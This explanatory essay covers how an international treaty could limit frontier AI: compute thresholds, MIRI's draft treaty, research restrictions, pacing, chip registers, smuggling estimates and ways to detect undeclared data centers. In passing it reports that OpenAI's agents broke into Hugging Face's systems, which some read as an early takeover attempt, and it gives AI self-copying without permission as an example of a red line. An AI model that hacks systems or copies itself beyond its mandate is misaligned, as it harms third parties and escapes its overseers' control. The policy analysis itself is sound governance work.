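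Baker replies that nuclear inspectors already work in private power plants full of equipment that could help make bombs. Countries with nuclear weapons opened their own commercial plants to inspection to reassure other countries that the rules wouldn't put them at a disadvantage. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting large data centers would cost roughly the same as nuclear inspections, or less. Nuclear inspections had a budget of about $150 million a year. The cost to business could be much higher, because a cap on training would limit the main product of a company like OpenAI, while CFCs were a small part of sales for the companies that made the most of them.

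Software is also easy to copy. A stolen model can spread to many places within hours, and no accounting system can track every copy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, while there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Baker proposes inspecting the chips, whose supply chain is more concentrated than uranium's. That works for the training of new frontier models, but not for copies already in circulation.

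AI also changes faster than treaties do. The IAEA finished the text of the Additional Protocol six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and many countries took much longer to adopt it. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, roughly their recent pace, they would double 18 times in six years. Two older treaties offer a partial solution. The chemical weapons ban covers future inventions by defining weapons according to their purpose, and members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts to chemicals already on its list, without a new ratification. An AI treaty could let its members adjust a training cap in the same way. But the United States and China might refuse to let other countries outvote them, and even a yearly vote could be too slow. Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that is easy to strengthen, since the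 strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

Finally, governments agree much less about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear weapons. Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do, and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 brought the superpowers close enough to war to make them negotiate seriously. Governments don't always wait for a catastrophe or complete proof. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, but the negotiators could at least point to measurements of the hole. People who have read the same reports on the Hugging Face attack still disagree about whether it was an early attempt at an AI takeover or a badly run test.

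## What exactly could an agreement limit?

The 1987 missile treaty worked partly because inspectors knew what a banned missile looked like. Nobody knows what superintelligence would look like, so a treaty to prevent it would have to limit something else. Governments could limit the chips, computation and research that go into frontier AI. They could slow the use of AI to build better AI. Or they could allow development but forbid particular uses and behaviors.

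| What the agreement limits | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | All AI computing, harmful or not | What the remaining chips are doing |
| Compute in a training run | The size of new models | Better methods, extra computation after training, and models that already exist |
| Research | The discovery of better methods | Small or secret teams, and ideas already in print |
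| AI-driven AI research | How fast one generation of models helps build the next | Progress by people and older models |
| Uses and behaviors | Specific harmful acts | The growing abilities that make those acts possible |

A cap on the number of chips is the least targeted option, because it would also restrict the services people already use. But if countries scrapped their AI chips and closed the chip factories, a government that broke the deal might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They preferred to keep existing services running, so their draft agreement mainly limits training compute.

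### MIRI's draft treaty

The fullest draft treaty so far, which MIRI published in November 2025, has complete articles and a commentary on each. Its main rules depend on how much compute a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, with monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

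These limits are low. Training the one-trillion-parameter model described earlier would take 90 times the banned amount of compute, and the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk only at ten times the banned amount. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows at what level models become dangerous and because they expect training methods to improve.

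A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to give inspectors supervised access to all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Without an exception, a Chinese inspector could stop an American start-up from training a model for more than about a week on $500,000 worth of chips.

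That is roughly what 16 Nvidia H100s cost in 2025, and the draft's limit for unregistered clusters is 16 H100-equivalents. Within 120 days, governments would have to place every larger cluster in a declared facility and register its location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. By the draft's calculations, 16 H100s running efficiently need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster could break the ban only very slowly. The authors acknowledge that clusters this small would be difficult to find.

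The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by a technical body that handles daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten a threshold immediately, which is far quicker than ratifying an amendment, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Any challenge inspection would also need the council's unanimous approval, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking one takes 31 of 41 votes. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the technical body collects and letting them run their own checks, including with their intelligence agencies.

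Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. A single member could act on credible evidence, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The same rule would apply to a member that broke the treaty. The draft cites the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Members would promise not to retaliate for justified attacks, but that promise would not bind a country that never joined.

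Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions in stages. Chip registration could also proceed in stages, for example with 10 days to declare data centers of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would better match the inspectors' capacity but give governments more time to hide smaller clusters.

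The draft is severe because of its assumptions about risk. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

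In the earlier comparison with cancer deaths, if such a halt delayed a cure by 20 years, about 200 million people would die, or 2.5% of the world's population. To save more lives than that on average, the halt would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, this means removing more than a quarter of the risk. By this comparison, the halt could never be justified if the chance were only 1%, though a shorter pause might be.

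### How a fixed threshold weakens

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a treaty bans training runs of that size or larger. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of r each year, training an equally capable model will take 10²⁶ / rᵗ FLOP after t years. If r is 3, that is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, so a developer could legally train the model with less than 4% of the treaty's limit.

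A threefold cut is at the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. The table uses both ends and a round number in between. The last column shows how long it would take before 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, could train the model within one year.

| Yearly cut in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Within reach of 16 H100s |
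|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | After 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | After 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | After 1.3 years |

After three years of 60-fold annual progress, 16 H100s could finish that run in eight hours, which is hard to believe. A rate that high probably can't last, but even one such year would ruin a treaty that allowed for threefold progress. Sudden jumps have happened before. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh on its own.

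The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have few clean comparisons between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure progress directly by tracking how much more capable models became with the same training compute. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

Some of this progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured efficiency gains may come from companies training at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. That would help a treaty, because a cap on scale would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken the cap, and small clusters would benefit less from the best methods. However, the evidence comes from pretraining, so it may not hold for the later stages of training.

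These rates differ from the rate at which AI gets cheaper to use. The price of an answer also falls when companies accept thinner margins, run smaller models or buy better chips, but these changes don't affect how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Better chips do make it cheaper to train one in violation of an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would make training the same model almost 60 times cheaper after three years.

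Negotiators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but the limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too. If that limit started at 16 H100s and was cut to a third each year, it would be about 0.6 of one chip after three years. Inspectors would then have to register individual chips, and eventually ordinary home computers.

### Reward training and long thinking

A compute threshold also needs a rule for what counts as training. Such a rule was fairly simple when pretraining used nearly all the compute. But in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good answers, the model makes many attempts at each problem before the developer adjusts its weights. On the chips, these attempts look much like ordinary use of the model.

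A model with 100 billion parameters might make 64 attempts at each of a million problems, writing 10,000 fragments of text each time. At two operations per parameter for each fragment, the attempts would use about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on only the best four attempts per problem, at six operations per parameter for each fragment, would add 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The total exceeds MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, but an inspector who counted only the second step would find the run well below it. A developer could also split a long run into several short ones, so inspectors would have to add them up.

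Definitions already differ on how to count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in training but doesn't specify whether the attempts count towards the total. Larsen and Dean, who propose limiting the compute that companies use for research, count the attempts as internal inference. Either choice could work, but two governments that chose differently might accuse each other of cheating.

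Models can also become more capable after training ends. Many now work through hard problems at length before answering, and they tend to do better the more computation they use. A training cap doesn't limit this computation. Barnett suggests the problem may be manageable if dangerous abilities need so much computation that only large data centers, which inspectors already monitor, can provide it. If they need less, the treaty would also have to control how people use models.

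Limiting a model that already exists would be much harder. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Its weights may fill only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett and the draft therefore both call for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, since monitoring training runs is no longer enough once one exists.

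### Can a treaty ban research?

If better methods weaken the threshold, a lasting treaty has to slow research into them. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but members would have to ban the rest, along with funding, publishing or teaching it. Research on specific applications, such as finding new drugs, would remain unrestricted unless it made AI more capable in general.

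Restricting research may not work, because a discovery might take only a few people and a whiteboard, and a technique that makes a drug-discovery model cheaper to train could do the same for a chatbot. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can advance the frontier. They count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, track their jobs and protect whistleblowers. Most researchers also want to obey the law, so ending funding and publication would stop much of the work. Scher and colleagues admit that a small team with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

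That headcount is becoming less useful because OpenAI's automated research intern can already do some of this work, and a secret project staffed mostly by AI agents would have few people to interview. Barnett acknowledges that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate research. He adds that researchers could move to countries outside the treaty, and that governments might refuse to let inspectors into secret military laboratories.

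Others object that the ban would be illiberal because it would let officials monitor scientists' careers and punish them for publishing mathematics. One footnote suggests that governments explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because without restrictions inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. They point to American law, which has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946. They also argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power.

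The point about home computers is persuasive for a halt that lasts decades. The nuclear precedent is weaker, because the American government developed the bomb in secret, while companies and universities have published AI research for years, and millions of people have studied it. Cryptography is a closer comparison, because the United States used arms export rules to hold back private development of it, then moved away from that approach in 1996. The argument about concentrated power also depends on someone being able to control superintelligence, which the paper describes as unlikely with present methods.

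A short treaty might not need a research ban if it started with a large safety margin. With a cap at a tenth of the compute governments considered dangerous, the margin would last about two years if training became three times as efficient each year, one year at a tenfold annual gain, and less than seven months at a 60-fold gain. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

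### Speed limits on AI that builds AI

Amodei rejects a halt of any length, calling pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits. In November 2026 he proposed a law for frontier companies based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI-driven research, and pacing. According to Parekh, pacing means blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security, which would require tests that reliably measure those levels.

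One new proposal is a speed limit. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company couldn't use the model to improve later models' capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Parekh notes that Anthropic's own 14-day version still allows safety and security work.

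Two estimates put the delay from the proposed wait at a few months, while Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Using a forecasting model from Lifland's group, Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

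Larsen and Dean would instead limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long, then sort the jobs into two groups, capabilities research and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of projects from the second group. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. A 15% cap would cut the compute for that research by more than three quarters, but the company could keep its hardware and sell more AI services.

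Dishonest companies could rent chips elsewhere or relabel capabilities research as safety work. Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6%. An honest company could also return to its earlier level of capabilities research if its total compute rose a little more than fourfold, because 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one. A treaty meant to last more than a year or two would therefore need to cap the amount of compute as well as the share.

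An agreement could combine a compute cap with a waiting period. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors the cap but ideally favors combining them, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period has more effect later. Both require reliable accounts of how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company could obey a waiting period on its main systems while running the new model on unmonitored chips.

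These proposals are for companies, mostly American ones. Two governments could adopt the same waiting period or cap, but each would then have to trust the other's auditors or send its own. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that supporters of pacing have not worked out what it would involve, and warns that unless they do, policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version. He considers a full pause a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position.

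### Red lines

Some people would rather start by prohibiting acts that almost everyone opposes. On September 22, 2025, Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent politicians and scientists signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear, verifiable prohibitions with strong enforcement.

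The call leaves governments to choose the prohibitions but gives examples of two kinds. One kind restricts what people do with AI, such as using it for mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons. The other restricts what AI systems do, whatever their users want, such as copying themselves without permission. A ban on uses would depend on purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would need no compute threshold, so better training methods wouldn't weaken it, and it wouldn't restrict medical research.

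Bans on behavior are harder to obey, because developers can't fully control what their models do. A rule against AI systems breaking into other people's computers would have made OpenAI responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI never meant its agents to attack anyone. Such a rule might push companies to test more carefully, but it would not stop them from building models whose behavior they can't predict, which is the danger MIRI's draft is meant to prevent.

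Red lines on how AI is used are politically difficult because the governments most likely to use it for mass surveillance are the least likely to ban that use. The American government also opposes global rules of any kind, as Kratsios told the UN Security Council days after the call. Less than a month before the deadline, the only red line that the United States and China have both put in writing is their 2024 agreement to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

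## Could undeclared chips and data centers be found?

A training cap, a waiting period or a halt could be enforced only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three jobs: following new chips from the factory, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the permitted amount of compute falls, because small data centers look like ordinary buildings. If inspectors can follow every new chip, though, they only have to do that search thoroughly once, when the agreement starts.

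### Following new chips

A register of chips would start at the factory. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes most of the chips. China has a smaller supply chain of its own. In a post on covert projects, MIRI suggests installing cameras in the factories and counting components at several stages of production, including defective ones meant for scrap. Each finished chip would enter the register under its serial number. The companies that package it, build it into a server, sell it and install it would each report the handover, and customs records would show when it crossed a border.

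The register is useful because different companies keep these records, so inspectors can compare them. Suppose memory makers ship enough memory for 1,000,000 chips, the factory reports 950,000 chips, and data centers report installing 930,000. Inspectors would have to account for 50,000 sets of memory and 20,000 chips. Many would be scrap, spares or goods in transit, but inspectors would have to check them in person.

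According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could begin at declared data centers by counting chips and setting up cameras, which needs no new technology. They would also need to look for chips the operator had not declared. Baker suggests searching areas that supposedly contain no chips and checking for secret rooms.

Future chips might let a server check their location. The server would send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip less than 300 kilometres away. However, anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign could reply from somewhere else, so this method probably needs better protected chips than today's.

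A government could try to avoid the register by building a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think that is infeasible for frontier AI chips today, because the factory would be too large and complex to hide.

### Chips already sold

Companies have made about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to the public figures that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

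Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of individual data centers covers only about 15% of the world's chips, partly because it includes only large sites. Governments that could demand sales records would do much better. The public totals are rough too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group found it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. Correcting the mistake removed around 1 million H100-equivalents, about the number of chips supposedly missing.

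American export controls have tested how well anyone can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Much of the rest concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at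 Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations.

Epoch AI then guesses that investigators detect 25% of smuggling, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 250,000, while 25% would imply 800,000 and 10% would imply 2 million. The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one probably sells. Its median is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first.

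Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI borrowed parts of that model for its dealer calculation, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same estimate into 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers a broader check, using two estimates. One analyst added up China's sources of compute, including rented Western chips, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI work needs and got 2.8 million, but acknowledged a good deal of guesswork. This method is too rough to reveal whether a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents had been hidden.

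Customs records can expose a leak before anyone traces individual chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Following individual shipments is much slower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Quartz reported, but Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, contradicted him.

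The Chinese government may have no trouble finding smuggled chips that the US government can't find, since selling them is legal inside China. An agreement would therefore probably need an amnesty that let owners declare these chips without losing them. Otherwise even owners with no plan to train a forbidden model would have a reason not to declare them.

### Searching for the buildings

Inspectors could also look for the data centers themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes five ways for a government to do this without the suspect's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

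Satellite imagery is the most developed method for finding undeclared data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the features that distinguish an AI data center from above. Repeated images also show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with the companies' announcements and reports that the two didn't always match. Heat images help show whether a finished site is running. Satellite Vu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises images detailed enough to show when a data center's cooling switches on, though the company is selling them.

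How well this works depends mostly on size. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten expect if the operator makes no effort to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer would see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
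| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from one test of software that searches satellite images. The software recognised every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods than the public knows about. On the other hand, a site is harder to find when a government is trying to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

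Epoch AI's success at mapping data centers is also slightly misleading as evidence that undeclared ones could be found, because its researchers usually start from news reports, permits or company documents and then look for the building. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the group's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources. The article also says that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute.

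Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data center's demand is large and nearly constant, while most businesses use less power at night. Analysts could also roughly estimate how much computation a site does from an accurate measurement of the power it draws. But other facilities have steady demand too, including refrigerated warehouses and the 137 cryptocurrency mines the US government has identified. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide probably draw more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. To get the electricity records, a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation or a spy with access to them.

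Purchase records could also help find undeclared data centers. A data center needs many specialised components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking suppliers' records for signs of undeclared sites. Banks could flag unusual payments to chip sellers, as they already flag suspected money laundering. These methods work best when the equipment crosses a border or comes from a company that cooperates. They would reveal less about a secret government project in a country that makes its own chips and whose suppliers answer to the government.

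A data center's builders, technicians and neighbours may know things that satellite images don't show, and a reward could persuade them to talk. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. Three of them shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. A Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by speaking out than an American banker would, so inspectors might have to interview staff regularly and in person to give them a chance to speak. Even then, a project could stay hidden for years. The Soviet germ weapons programme ran for well over a decade before defectors revealed its size.

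If three detection methods each miss half of all secret sites, and their failures are unrelated, using all three together misses only one site in eight. But satellite images and power records are both less useful when a site is small, so combining them helps less than this calculation suggests. Purchase records and tips from insiders add more because they fail for different reasons.

### How large is a forbidden training run?

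Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, and a government secretly tries to complete one in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice, would complete 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The run would therefore need about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts.

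This is well above the size that satellite images reliably reveal, but changing one assumption can bring it close to that size. The newer chips in the table do four times as many operations for the same power, a gain that would take roughly four to five years if computation per watt grew by 30 to 40% a year.

| Training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
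| 10²⁶ FLOP in one year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in two years | 4,000 | 5.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, newer chips | 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in one year, newer chips | 200 | 0.28 megawatts |

A secret training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty would need about as much power as a large supermarket, so satellites would be nearly useless for enforcing that limit directly. The draft relies instead on its register of chip clusters, which is one reason owners would have to report even very small ones.

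Training more slowly would give inspectors more time to find a secret project. If they had a 10% chance of discovering it each month, they would catch a 90-day run 27% of the time and a one-year run 72% of the time. The slower run would use a smaller site, which should lower the monthly chance, but over the year more people would come and go and the equipment would need more repairs. The cheating government would also end up with a model whose design was a year old.

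### How much could a government hide?

Nobody has measured how many chips would go undeclared, but two groups that favor strong agreements have published estimates. MIRI guesses in a post that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be missing from the register. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would take about ten months to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and 500,000 would take six days. The range therefore runs from a modest problem to a complete failure of the agreement. MIRI expects the number to fall over time because chips break and a working register would stop hidden projects from replacing them, but it knows of no good estimate of how long that would take.

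The more detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, describes the United States and China jointly regulating AI and delaying superintelligence until 2040. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China hides them and the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the deal begins (an 80% range, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

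Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the Plan A group's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in data centers the size of small cities, and investigators could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander also reports the group's calculation that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

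The calculation depends on the hidden project falling far behind. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, so the hidden project's 1.5 million is less than 1%. The plan lets legal computing power keep growing but restricts better algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder", since companies could quickly turn the extra chips to research on more capable AI if the deal collapsed. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has substantial uncertainty.

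A small share of the world's chips can still be a lot of computing power. By the earlier arithmetic, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two days. Secret computing power on that scale might be tolerable under a pacing agreement, where monitored companies in both countries would have much stronger models. It would be far more dangerous under a halt like MIRI's, because a secret project would only have to reach the level that everyone else had agreed to avoid. Even a few hidden chips would be useful for research. MIRI's post cites a study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test.

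Under a halt, inspectors would also have little idea what a secret project might have achieved after five or ten years. MIRI's post discusses running a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to as many chips as a cheat might have, to find out. The post leaves open whether this is a good idea. The project would show governments what dangers to expect, but it might do so by building the kind of AI they had agreed not to build.

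### Training spread across many sites

All of the power figures above apply only if the chips are in one place. Developers have traditionally needed to keep them together because chips working on the same model must constantly exchange results, but researchers are steadily reducing how much the chips have to exchange. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that cut the data traffic between distant sites about a hundredfold, and points out that much AI policy assumes dangerous training will happen in large data centers.

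If that assumption fails, a government could spread a forbidden run across sites that each look unremarkable. Finding one of them wouldn't prove much, since its owner could say it was being used for something harmless. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than hunting for buildings. A register would show that 30,000 chips were missing whether they were in one warehouse or in hundreds. The paper also warns that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

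MIRI found a related weakness in its draft treaty. The draft banned networks of small clusters from training a model together, but it didn't require anyone to register a cluster below 16 H100-equivalents, so the ban would have been hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing power were below the limit. In MIRI's simulation, this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to a scale that nobody has tried, so both figures are uncertain.

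With that change, MIRI calculates that a cheater would need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians to set it up and maintain it. This is a strong argument, because every extra site adds a chance of a tip, a suspicious purchase or an accident. But it depends on the very low registration limit. If governments registered only clusters above 1,000 chips, because smaller ones were too much trouble, a cheater would need far fewer secret sites, and far fewer people might talk.

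MIRI also relies on challenge inspections, which might uncover evidence linking one undeclared site to the others. But its draft would let the United States and China, the two countries best able to build a network of such sites, each veto challenge inspections on their own territory.

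## Could inspectors check what chips are doing without seeing secrets?

With a complete register, inspectors would know where a country's AI chips are, but not whether a given rack is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. No host would let inspectors log in to the machines to find out, even though that would be the simplest way. The machines hold the model's weights, the developer's code, customers' conversations and possibly military plans. Inspectors need to find out whether the host is keeping one rule, without the host having to reveal anything else.

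According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors at a known data center have to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, and that nothing else ran alongside it. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure properties such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and spying. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, but they only work if enough people know about a violation and one of them talks or lies badly. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. The technical layers don't need anyone to talk, but the paper predicts that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

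### Limiting the connections between chips

When thousands of chips train one model, groups of them work on different data and then must exchange their corrections to the weights. Answering questions takes much less traffic, because a group that holds a whole copy of the model only takes in text and sends text back. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this difference. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a very slow link to everything else. They would need to visit and monitor the site, but they would never see any code. Minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough.

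A full set of corrections to a model with one trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, at one byte per parameter. Sending it once over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The same link could carry the text of about ten novels every second.

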